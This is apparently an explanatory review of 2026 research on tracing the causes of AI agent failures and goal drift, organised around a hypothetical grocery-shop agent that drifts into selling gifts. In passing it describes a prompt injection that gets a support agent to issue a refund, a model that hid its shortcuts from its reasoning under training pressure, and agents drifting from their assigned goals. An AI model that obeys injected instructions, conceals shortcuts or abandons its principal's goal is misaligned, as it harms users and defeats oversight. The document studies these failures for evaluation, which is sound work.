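*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu et al., 2026) uses this kind of structure in STRACE, a system that improves agents by finding where their failures began. A language model reads the agent's code and lists the data dependencies, where one module uses something another produced, and the control dependencies, where one module determines whether another runs. When a run fails, STRACE starts from the step where the error appeared and follows these dependencies backward, ignoring steps that could not have influenced the error. A model then looks for the error's origin in the remaining steps and rewrites the instructions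 of the module responsible.

STRACE and CCE both trace backward, but STRACE starts from a failure and CCE from a success. In one STRACE example, an agent that repairs proofs about computer programs kept calling the same repair module until it ran out of time. The problem appeared in that module, but STRACE traced it to an earlier decision to send the task there. Of 25 failed runs examined, STRACE attributed 12 to a module upstream of the one where the error appeared.

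On a benchmark of such proofs, STRACE raised the agent's success rate from 42.5% to 58.5%. Only part of that gain can come from causal tracing, because STRACE also selects which failures to learn from. In a smaller comparison, the complete system reached 56%. Without the tracing step, it reached 54%, whether the model saw the full trajectory or only the step with the error. If these percentages come from the same 50 tasks as the paper's scaling experiment, the difference is a single task. But tracing halved the cost, from $5.93 with full trajectories to $2.96.

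The researchers also damaged the dependency map on purpose:

| Dependency map | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 25% of links removed | 54% |
| 10% of links removed | 56% |
| Original | 56% |
| 25% more links added at random | 56% |
| 10% more links added at random | 62% |

Having a causal map improved agent performance, but a map with random extra links worked as well as the original or better. Chang and colleagues see this as evidence that STRACE tolerates errors. It also means that better agent performance is weak evidence that a causal map is accurate.

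A map drawn from an agent's code shows which modules can affect each other, but not which step affected another in a particular run. It also depends on a model's judgment, since a model draws it from the code and may add links that do not exist. Evaluators can use this method only if they have access to the agent's code or similar documentation.

We would learn little from the code of an agent like the grocery's, because one language model makes most of its decisions by reading the recent history and choosing what to do next. Any entry in that history can affect the decision, so a data-dependency map would link the October note to every entry the model could still read. Someone would still have to work out which of those entries mattered.

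Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a definition that addresses this. They say that a step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would make its action much less valuable:

Q(action, history without the earlier step) < Q(action, full history) − δ

Here Q is how well the run is expected to go after the action, and δ is the smallest drop in Q that counts. For example, the decision to call a supplier has a much lower Q if the agent's history no longer contains the phone number.

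This is close to the necessity test but differs in two ways. First, deleting an entry from the history removes the agent's knowledge of an event, but the event still happened. If the grocery's agent had no record of the broken fridge, the shelf would still be empty. Second, Yuan and colleagues assume that a trajectory contains no redundant steps, so every step has a path to the end. The share of steps on the causal chain is therefore always 100%, and the grocery's logo could not appear on the map. This assumption is harmless for their purpose of deciding when an agent should hand part of a task to another agent, but it rules out the most basic score that psychologists compute.

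Their system estimates dependencies during a run. They compared its predictions with annotations of "bridge" links, whose removal would split the map into separate parts. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system had an F1 score of 0.66, although the tasks averaged fewer than three such links. Predicting links in advance is harder than finding them in a finished log, so a judge with the complete trajectory might do better.

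## Can causal links be tested by rerunning the agent?

A coder who applies the necessity test to a story can only imagine what would have happened without an event. But an evaluator can often run a replay, which means restarting an agent from a chosen step with something removed or changed and seeing what it does next.

### Measuring the effect of a step

Suppose the grocery's owner suspects that the first box of mugs led to the end of food sales. If the shop is a simulation with a saved state for every step, an evaluator can return to July and run the rest of the year many times. In half of the replays the agent buys the mugs, as it originally did. In the other half the software blocks the purchase. The effect of the purchase is

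Effect = P(outcome with the step) − P(outcome without the step)

If the agent stops ordering food in 7 of 10 replays with the mugs and in 3 of 10 without them, the estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.67, so the mugs may have made no difference. If the same rates held over 100 replays with the mugs and 100 without, the interval would narrow to between 0.26 and 0.51.

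The outcome can be any later event, so the same formula can test a single arrow in a causal map, such as the one from the broken fridge to the mugs. The formula also replaces the story coder's yes or no with a number. In this example, the mugs are neither necessary nor sufficient for the end of food sales, but they seem to make it more likely.

The evaluator needs to replay both versions, even though the log already records what happened with the mugs, because the agent might act differently in another run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) show how much this matters. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Another model read each run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there five times. As a placebo, the agent also continued five times from the same step with its original action.

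As a placebo, Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, an evaluator would credit those successes to whatever change they had made. Changes made by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail. With a better e-mail, it succeeded in five of five replays, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five replays, compared with three successes in five with the original refund.

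### What does it mean to remove a step?

An evaluator can change a step in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Change | In the grocery | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The July order for mugs does not go through. | What if the agent had never bought the mugs? |
| Delete the record | The mugs sell out, but the agent's history does not mention them. | Did it matter that the agent knew about the mugs? |
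| Replace the action | The agent buys bread for the empty shelf. | Would a different choice have kept the shop on course? |
| Redraw the action | The agent decides again what to do in July. | How much depended on this decision? |

Deleting the record of an event measures only the effect of the agent seeing that record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that deletion can also create an impossible situation, because the history no longer matches the world. The grocery's agent would find money from mug sales in the bank with no explanation for it. To measure the full effect of an event, the evaluator has to restart the run from before it happened.

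Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, samples the agent's action again at a step instead of removing the step, because removal can put the agent in a situation it would never normally meet. But if the agent makes the same choice every time, the measured effect is zero, even when much depended on that choice. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the new action differs from the original.

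### Causal Agent Replay

Redrawing is the basis of Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, a system released in June 2026 that looks for the step that caused a failure. It treats a trajectory as a structural causal model, which is a set of rules that produce each variable from its causes and some randomness. At step k, the agent has a state sₖ, made up of its instructions, its tools and everything in its history. The language model draws an action aₖ from a probability distribution π that depends on this state:

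aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)

The environment returns a result oₖ, which becomes part of the next state. After the last step, a function chosen by the evaluator scores the outcome from 0 to 1. An intervention overrides one part of this process and lets the later steps follow from the change. Shah defines five interventions: redrawing an action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history and swapping the language model.

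To estimate the effect of one step, the system keeps all earlier steps as recorded, redraws that step and runs the agent to the end several times. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the decision can prevent the refund, but redrawing the confirmation can't, because the money has already gone.

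Resampling one step of a trajectory also resamples every step after it. If an evaluator resamples the agent's decision about the grocery's logo in May, the agent will also decide again about the mugs in July. In some replays it will then keep selling food, and the logo will seem to have mattered. Shah solves this by choosing the point of commitment, which is the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome.

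Mahale examined this problem in an artificial four-step process. One step retrieves information, another usually acts on it, and the other two affect nothing. Redrawing the irrelevant first step changed the average outcome by exactly as much as redrawing the retrieval step. Mahale's alternative reuses the recorded random numbers for the later steps, so those steps change only if the redrawn step affects them. Irrelevant steps then have an effect of exactly zero. However, the retrieval step also scored zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancelled out.

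The two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule always identified the step that carried out the decision, while Mahale's measure usually identified the one that supplied the information. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since Shah's rule finds the last chance to change the outcome and Mahale's measure finds the source of the difference.

A placebo is a simpler way to screen out irrelevant steps. Both sides of the comparison restart from the same step, but only one side changes it, and both redraw everything after it. In Mahale's process, the average effect would be 0 for the irrelevant first step and 0.45 for the retrieval step, on an outcome scale from 0 to 1. This method needs more replays than reusing the random numbers, because chance differences between the two sides do not cancel.

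### Dividing credit between steps

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice only if it misreads the invoice and also skips a check. In the recorded run, it did both. If we rerun either step, the agent makes the same mistake 30% of the time. Rerunning only the first step cuts the probability of payment from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Rerunning only the second has the same effect. The two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the original payment probability of 1.

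The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, avoids this double counting. Let v(S) be the probability of the bad outcome when the steps in the set S stay as recorded and the agent redraws the others. For two steps, the first step's share is

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is the difference that keeping step 1 makes while the agent redraws step 2. The second is the difference it makes while step 2 stays as recorded. In the invoice example, the failure is certain if both steps stay as recorded, so v({1, 2}) = 1. With one step fixed the probability is 0.3, and with neither it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Then

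φ₁ = ½ (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The second step gets the same share. Together they make 0.91, which is exactly the difference between keeping both mistakes and redrawing both steps.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process with the same structure, in which two steps jointly caused the failure and the third was irrelevant. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91. This shows the calculation works when the causes are known. Shah planted causes only in artificial processes, though, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a language model's trajectories.

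The full calculation covers every combination of steps that could stay fixed, which means 1,024 combinations for ten steps and more than a million for 20. Shah's system therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of orderings. An evaluator with a long log would still have to narrow it down to a few steps first.

### Looking for a change that rescues the run

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) takes a failed run and looks for steps where a correction could have made it succeed. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the system substitutes each one and works out what would follow. The step counts as causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success.

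The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The system fully checked repairs by execution only on the programming tasks, where it ran the corrected code against tests.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the system checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 330 | 52% | A model predicted the outcome |
| Programming | 488 | 41% | Tests run on the code |
| Hard web-search questions | 146 | 22% | A model graded the modified run |
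| Medical web-search questions | 335 | 44% | A model graded the modified run |

Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of the web-search repairs by hand and, leaving out unclear cases, confirmed 20 of 22 for the hard questions and 25 of 29 for the medical ones. A larger concern is that the model proposing corrections could see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. On the hard web-search questions, hiding the answer cut the success rate of the proposals from 63% to 41%. Some of the repairs may therefore have supplied the answer rather than fixed the mistake.

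There was also no placebo, and counting the best of three attempts makes lucky successes more likely. If an agent recovers by itself 27.7% of the time, as it did in Canale and Soulis's random restarts, at least one of three changes that do nothing will appear to work 62% of the time. This problem doesn't affect the programming tests, which give the same result each time, but it would matter for an agent that makes new decisions after each change.

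Even a genuine repair shows only that a different action at that step could have prevented the failure. In the grocery, telling the agent in October to reread the January assignment might restore food sales. October would then be a good time to intervene, although the shop began changing direction earlier.

### Deleting one document at a time

Search agents suit this kind of experiment because an evaluator can delete a document from the trajectory without altering the outside world. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (July 2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with a small language model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They sampled 1,000 questions. For runs with more than one turn, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point, which produced 23,322 comparisons.

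To answer one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model given only this passage couldn't have answered the question, but the agent needed the passage to know whose party to look up next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence.

Each document's deletion was scored by its effect on the final answer, the next search and the number of turns. The correlation between this score and how much the document helped a model that read it alone was −0.026, so a document's usefulness in isolation barely predicted its effect on the search. In 35.7% of the comparisons, the document didn't help the model that read it alone, but deleting it hurt the agent.

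This percentage is less informative than it looks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that only 3% of the documents helped the lone reader, while 37% of deletions hurt the agent. Two unrelated measures with those rates would produce the same overlap. On average, the final answers were also very slightly better without the deleted documents. Some of the apparent harm may come from disturbing the search rather than from losing the specific document. Deleting documents already known to be irrelevant would show how much harm the disturbance causes.

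The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. Names typical of the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in irrelevant documents. The Hawaii passage illustrates the risk of judging an agent's steps in isolation. An evaluator who asked only whether each step helped answer the question could easily mark the most important one as a dead end.

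### Attribution without a replay

In most research on why agents fail, a judge reads the log, much as the models that draw causal graphs do, and names the decisive step. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which annotators labelled the earliest decisive error. According to Shah, the best method at first found the exact step only about 14% of the time.

Accuracy has since improved. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% on the short, automatically generated runs and 29.1% on the longer, hand-crafted ones. The highest overall figure in recent papers appears to be 50.0%, in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under common conditions in *CoLFA*. Their own method came first in every setting, leading by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points in the four main ones. They gave the judge the correct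 answer to each Who&When task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have. The benchmark is also dated, since its runs came from systems built on GPT-4o (*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, 2026).

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in longer logs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Five existing methods found the exact step in 3% to 13% of these runs, compared with 30% to 36% on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues' own method found it in 24.1%. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

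People also disagree about which step is the right answer. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, but a judge that misses the official label may still have found a reasonable place to intervene.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers successful actions and refusals as well as unsafe actions. Its benchmark has 1,351 labelled trajectories, which are fairly short despite the title, averaging 7 to 22 components depending on the subset. One of its methods deletes an earlier component and calculates how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same action. The component it ranked first matched the label 53.7% of the time. For unsafe actions, the method was right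 in 85% of cases when the labelled cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when the cause was further back. The method changes what the model reads, as a replay does, but the agent doesn't continue from the change, so the method can't show what the agent would have done instead.

Replays can supply labels that don't depend on an annotator's opinion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark with 12,326 labels. Its designers replayed the opening of a run and inserted one error, so they knew where the error was. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier could pick out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems by reading each step's reasoning separately. The inserted errors evidently look different from ordinary steps, so a judge could score well on these runs without tracing any causes.

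Canale and Soulis avoid labels by scoring whether a model's change rescues the run. They also ranked the 13 models by how often each agreed with the step most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first in that ranking but eighth by repair score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, although the differences in repair scores between models were too small to be statistically reliable.

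### When removing a cause changes nothing

A replay can still miss a real cause because it has the same weaknesses as the necessity test. Suppose a candle supplier had also written to the grocery in July. When the software blocks the mug order, the agent buys candles instead, which sell just as well, and it still gives up food in October. The candles are a backup cause, so blocking the mug order has no measurable effect on the end of food sales, even though the mugs started the gift business in the original run. Blocking both purchases would show that the agent needed some successful gift to change direction. Choosing a more specific outcome, such as an October note about mugs, would also reveal the link.

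Sometimes two sufficient causes are both present, like the lumberjack's two log deliveries for the magic staff. Replays would give each delivery an effect of zero, but the Shapley formula handles this case better. Here v is the probability of success with only the deliveries in S. It is 0 with no delivery and 1 with either or both, so

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

Each delivery gets half the credit. Similarly, the Hawaii agent might read in its first search, and again in its third, that Lingle was a Republican. Deleting only the later passage would make no difference, but deleting both might leave the agent without an answer.

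Agents can also make up for an omitted step. If the software blocks the grocery's February contract, the agent might find another wholesaler in March. Food sales would start a month late, but the December balance could be almost the same. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' count of turns includes the extra work even if the agent reaches the same answer. The longer a replay runs, the more chances the agent has to recover, so an early step may have little effect on the final outcome even if the next ten steps depended on it. Measuring the effect on a nearby event as well as on the ending makes such a link easier to detect.

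A clearly nonzero effect is therefore good evidence that a step mattered, provided the comparison includes a placebo, but an effect near zero is much weaker evidence that the step did not matter.

A replay average also differs slightly from the story coder's judgment. It estimates how often food sales end in runs that start from the same July, while the coder asks whether they would have ended in this particular run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question about a particular run by using what the agent did to infer how it would act in changed circumstances. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game hides from a bear. If it had met a lion instead, it would probably still have been cautious, even if that meant choosing a different option from the menu. For the grocery, an evaluator might treat the agent's other purchases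 that year as evidence of how readily it would have switched to candles.

### Randomness, cost and actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a saved state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original continuation. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Five copies restored from the same state always matched each other, so comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed that they differed from the original.

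Pakhomov and Nijkamp's saved states had left out the random-number generator's current position. Once they saved that too, every run matched. The mismatches never changed the final grade in this experiment, but they could matter when testing individual causal links. Language models also add randomness. Shah notes that, when run on a provider's servers, they can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. An evaluator who compares averages can accept this variation, as long as it is the same on both sides of the comparison.

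Cost is a greater obstacle for long trajectories. Testing each of 3,000 steps with ten replays on each side takes 60,000 replays, which equals 30,000 full runs if the average replay covers half the trajectory. Three recent models cost $104 to $810 per run on the current vending test, so the replays would cost about $3 million to $24 million. Testing only the ten most suspicious steps would cost about $10,000 to $81,000. A judge's causal map could help choose those steps, and stopping each replay at the next relevant event would cost far less than continuing to December.

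Many real environments can't be reset. An evaluator can't take back an e-mail to a supplier or undo the dismissal of an employee at Andon Market. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. When an agent has real customers, an evaluator can still edit a copy of the history and repeatedly ask the model for its next action without carrying any out. The grocery's owner could show the model its records up to October with the mug sales removed, and count how often it still decides to stop ordering food. This would test whether the sales figures influenced the decision, but it wouldn't show what the customers or the wholesaler would have done next.

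## Does a causally coherent trajectory show that the agent kept its goal?

Replays can confirm that the links in a causal map are real, but even an accurate map does not show that an agent kept its goal. The events in the grocery agent's year are tightly linked, yet the year ended with no food on the shelves. Causal coherence supports only the weaker conclusion that the steps were not random. To judge whether the agent kept its goal, an evaluator also needs to know what the agent was told to do and what it knew at each step.

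### The choice of ending

A coder finds the causal chain by tracing links back from an outcome, so the score depends on which outcome the coder picks. Suppose a second agent runs an identical shop. Its first six steps are the same as the first agent's, from the sales records to the broken fridge, and then the two shops diverge.

| Step | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | July: buys mugs to fill the empty shelf | July: pays to have the fridge repaired |
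| 8 | September: spends the repair money on more mugs | August: orders milk again and sells it all autumn |
| 9 | October: stops ordering food | November: the wholesaler goes bankrupt, and nobody else can deliver before January |
| 10 | December: the gifts sell out | December: the shelves are empty |

The second agent kept to its assignment and had bad luck. The share of steps on the causal chain depends on the ending:

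| Traced back from | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened in December | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| Food on the shelves in December | 0 | 0 |
| Food on the shelves at any time | 4/10 | 7/10 |

In the first row, the agent that drifted scores higher. The second shop's empty shelves trace back through the bankruptcy to the contract with that wholesaler, then to the failed order and the sales records. The fridge repair and the autumn milk are dead ends, because the shelves would still have been empty in December without them.

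Tracing back from the assigned goal doesn't help, because neither shop had food in December. The AgentWorld metric gives every failed run a zero for the same reason. The owner also asked for a profit, and a coder who traced back from that goal would give the first shop 9/10 again.

An evaluator could report the scores in both of the first two rows. A high score for the actual ending and a zero for the assigned one would show that the run reached a different ending. But the second shop has a similar pattern, with 5/10 in place of 9/10, so an evaluator can use the two scores to flag a run for inspection but not to tell drift from bad luck.

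The third row does better because the agent has to keep food on the shelves all year, so a coder can trace back from every occasion when food arrived. Only three of the second shop's steps then fall outside the chain, and only one of them, the logo, was the agent's own doing. This method works for goals that an agent can partly achieve. An agent that spends a week looking for a lost contract and never finds it has no partial success to trace back from. For such a goal, the coder has to score each step by its purpose, as the goal-based scores do, rather than by what it led to.

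### Careful steps that lead nowhere

Suppose an agent asks three wholesalers for prices and signs a contract with the cheapest. It would have signed the same contract without asking the other two, so those two enquiries are dead ends under the necessity test. A daily check of the fridge thermometer is also a dead end on every day the fridge works, and so is checking whether a late delivery has arrived.

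Such steps can matter a lot. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models build towers from blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging n measurements divides the typical error by √n, so averaging four measurements of an 8 cm block reduces it from 0.8 cm to 0.4 cm.

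Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first part of a building task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Most then failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

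An agent that is careless in this way would get a higher causal score. The fifth measurement of a block usually confirms the first four, so the tower would be the same without it, and the measurement is a dead end. An agent that measures each block once therefore has fewer dead ends than one that measures each block five times.

The best reply is to change the result of a check instead of removing the check. A step belongs on the map if a different result would have changed what the agent did next. An evaluator can test this by replaying the trajectory with the thermometer showing 15°C. The uneventful checks were protecting the food supply if the agent now calls a repair service, and were an empty routine if it carries on as before.

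This test still correctly leaves some steps as dead ends. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first search identified the actress it needed for its answer. The agent then ran three more searches on the same film.

An agent can take useless steps without losing its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. It still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs. A count of dead ends would detect the distraction, even though the agent was still heading for its goal.

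### Steps the agent never took

The first shop's worst failures were that nobody repaired the fridge and nobody ordered milk in November. A causal network cannot represent these omissions, just as it cannot represent the failure to sell holdings in the stock-trading simulation.

Story coders record states as well as events, so a coder could add "the fridge is still broken" and link it to the missing milk. But the agent also never insured the shop or bought a second fridge, so the coder needs a standard for which omissions count. The coder can use the subgoals that follow from the owner's instructions as that standard.

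What the agent is able to do provides another. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which an agent uses its abilities for the goal it was given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the agent's ability − random result)

Testing each part of the task separately gives an estimate of the agent's ability. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If an agent measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds one of 16 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. An agent with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it performs as well as those skills allow.

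Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

In the grocery case, an evaluator could give the agent only the job of getting a fridge repaired. If the agent does this easily, lack of skill doesn't explain why it left the July repair undone. The method assumes that the agent understands how the parts of the larger task fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like a lack of effort.

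### When the owner changes her mind

Suppose the owner had written in late September that she was tired of milk and wanted a gift shop. The agent would then have been obeying her when it made its October decision. Its steps would be the same, and the causal map would gain only one event and an arrow or two. A causal score could not be used to distinguish the two cases, and a score based on comparing every step with the January instructions would count the obedience as drift. That second score would also be higher for the models in Menon and colleagues' experiments that kept pursuing an old goal after the researchers had replaced it.

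An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by recording each instruction with its date and author, and comparing every step with the instructions in force at the time. If the agent stopped ordering food on 5 October and the owner's message arrived on 20 October, the message doesn't justify the decision. If the message came first, replaying the trajectory without it would show whether the agent would have switched anyway.

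Deciding what counts as an instruction is harder. The owner might only write "Great work on the mugs!" A customer might ask for more gifts, or a supplier might tell the agent to drop groceries. An agent could treat any of these as a new assignment, so the evaluator should decide who can change the goal, and how explicit they have to be, before reading the log. Some assignments leave the choice to the agent. If the owner had said in January to do whatever keeps the shop open, the October decision might be unwise, but it would not depart from the goal.

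### Stated reasons and actual conduct

Suppose the grocery agent writes in its September notes that it is ordering mugs to pay for the fridge repair. A coder who believes the notes will link the order to the repair and count it toward the food goal. But the log shows that the agent paid for the mugs with money from the repair fund.

An agent's reasons can become less informative if its developer trains on them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

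Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the model was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46.

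This was one small run, and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. So the result is a reason for caution about reasoning that was penalized in training, but it doesn't show that reasoning is generally worthless. Even at the start, though, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

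It makes sense to score actions and reasons separately. One coder maps the causal links in the run using only the agent's actions and observations, and another lists the reason the agent gave for each action. The evaluator can then compute the share of stated reasons that match a link in the first coder's map. In the September example, the first coder would find that money left the repair fund but no repair was made, so the stated reason would not match.

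An agent's statement that it is giving up on food is strong evidence of drift, because the agent has little to gain from saying so falsely. But a statement that food remains its priority is only weak evidence of consistency, as seen in the models that inherited goal drift.

### Judging with the ending in view

A person who knows that the grocery became a gift shop may read the July mugs as the start of a plan, although the agent's only goal in July was to fill a shelf. Language-model judges usually read the whole log, so their judgments may contain the same error.

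*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judging an agent's actions with and without hindsight. The agents did simulated household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. The researchers picked moments in successful runs when an agent stood at the table with a cold mug and could either put it down at once or go and heat it first. They then asked six models whether the agent's next action had helped. The models saw either the run up to that action or the whole run, without the label saying that it had succeeded.

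All six models gave higher scores with hindsight. The average score from a model called JEV rose from 0.41 to 0.59 for the same actions.

Liu and colleagues consider this an improvement, with good evidence. In one run, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Without hindsight, JEV's score was 0.79 for putting the cold mug away and only 0.20 for opening the microwave. With the full run in view, the first score fell to 0.60 and the second rose to 0.76. The score for a pointless second look around the room stayed at about 0.24, so hindsight did not simply raise every score because the run had gone well.

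The wording of the question made a large difference. With the whole run in view, JEV scored two kinds of action as follows:

| Question | Actions that completed a subgoal | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.66 | 0.30 |

With the first question, the ending outweighs everything else. Asking for a rating of how well a run was going at each step could have the same flaw. The scores from the second question were also useful for training. A small model trained on them completed 82.9% of its tasks, compared with 78.3% when JEV scored each action without seeing what followed, and 69.3% when JEV saw the whole run but answered the first question.

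Hindsight therefore helps a judge decide what an action led to. Goal consistency depends on what the agent was trying to do when it acted, and later events can mislead a judge about that. For the grocery, a judge should see the log only up to July when deciding whether the mugs served the food goal, and the whole log when deciding whether they led to the gift business. An evaluator can check for bias by attaching two different endings to the same first half of a log. If the judge scores that half differently, the scores depend partly on the ending. Liu and colleagues' runs had at most 30 actions, and a log with thousands gives a judge many more chances to see a pattern that isn't there.

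### Forgotten goals and misplaced goals

Other researchers have tried to measure the pursuit of goals directly. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, divides goal drift into two failures. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the agent's later decisions, as when a grocery agent forgets about the fridge repair. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but attaches it to the wrong object, as when it remembers the repair but sends the technician to the ice-cream freezer. Arjmandi argues that the two need different fixes. Repeatedly showing the agent each goal next to the object it concerns should help with binding drift. Commitment drift can build up even when the goal is prominent in a short context, so code outside the model has to keep the plan.

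Arjmandi built an agent to play simple video games in which ordinary code, not the language model, keeps the plan and checks which object each action hits. Arjmandi can switch off the stored plan or a display that shows the model each goal next to its object, but the code that checks targets always stays on. In every run, the code also computes the plan that the complete system would have followed, hides it from the model, and compares each action with it. Because this hidden plan lists what the agent should have done, the score can include omissions.

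With the plan switched off, the rate of abandoned steps rose from 0 to 1, and the rate of wrong objects stayed at 0. This result comes from only two usable runs of one game. The agent also could not see the plan it was supposedly abandoning, so a large departure from it was unsurprising.

Binding drift never appeared in the experiment. Switching off the display meant to prevent it changed neither rate, because the code still checked the targets. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two failures can occur separately. Also, no agent completed a level in 52 runs. Distinguishing the two failures is still useful when labelling a log, since a causal map could be equally well connected in both cases.

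Such a measure can easily go wrong. In one run, an early bug made the program credit clicks to the wrong object 96 times and report drift that had not happened.

### Drift made of reasonable steps

Shen and colleagues describe goal drift as emerging "gradually from locally plausible actions", when a temporary subgoal replaces the main goal. Their search agent kept investigating a film it no longer needed. In a team of agents, a verifier kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, because its job was to reject anything doubtful.

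They trained a second model, the steering agent, to watch the first. At each step it reads the task and the recent history and makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to step in. If the answer is yes, it reasons at greater length and writes an intervention. The training data come from replays, in which the researchers try several interventions at one step and compare the results with runs that continue undisturbed:

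Priority of a step = average of |success rate with an intervention − success rate without one|

Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time when left alone, and 70%, 50% and 30% of the time after three different interventions. The priority is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.17. The steering agent learns to step in where the priority is high.

The trained steering agent raised performance by 6.66 points across seven question-answering benchmarks, with about one intervention per task. The same model without this training raised it by only 1.84 points, and it made results worse in a team of five agents. An evaluator who asks a capable model to watch for drift without training it to do so may therefore gain little.

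The gains do not show that the steering agent detects drift specifically. Priority measures how much an intervention could change the result, for better or worse, so a step can have high priority because the agent is stuck on a hard question and needs a hint, even though it is working on the right thing. The steering agent's advice also depends on how success is defined. If the grocery's steering agent learned from the December balance, it might encourage the mugs.

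### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

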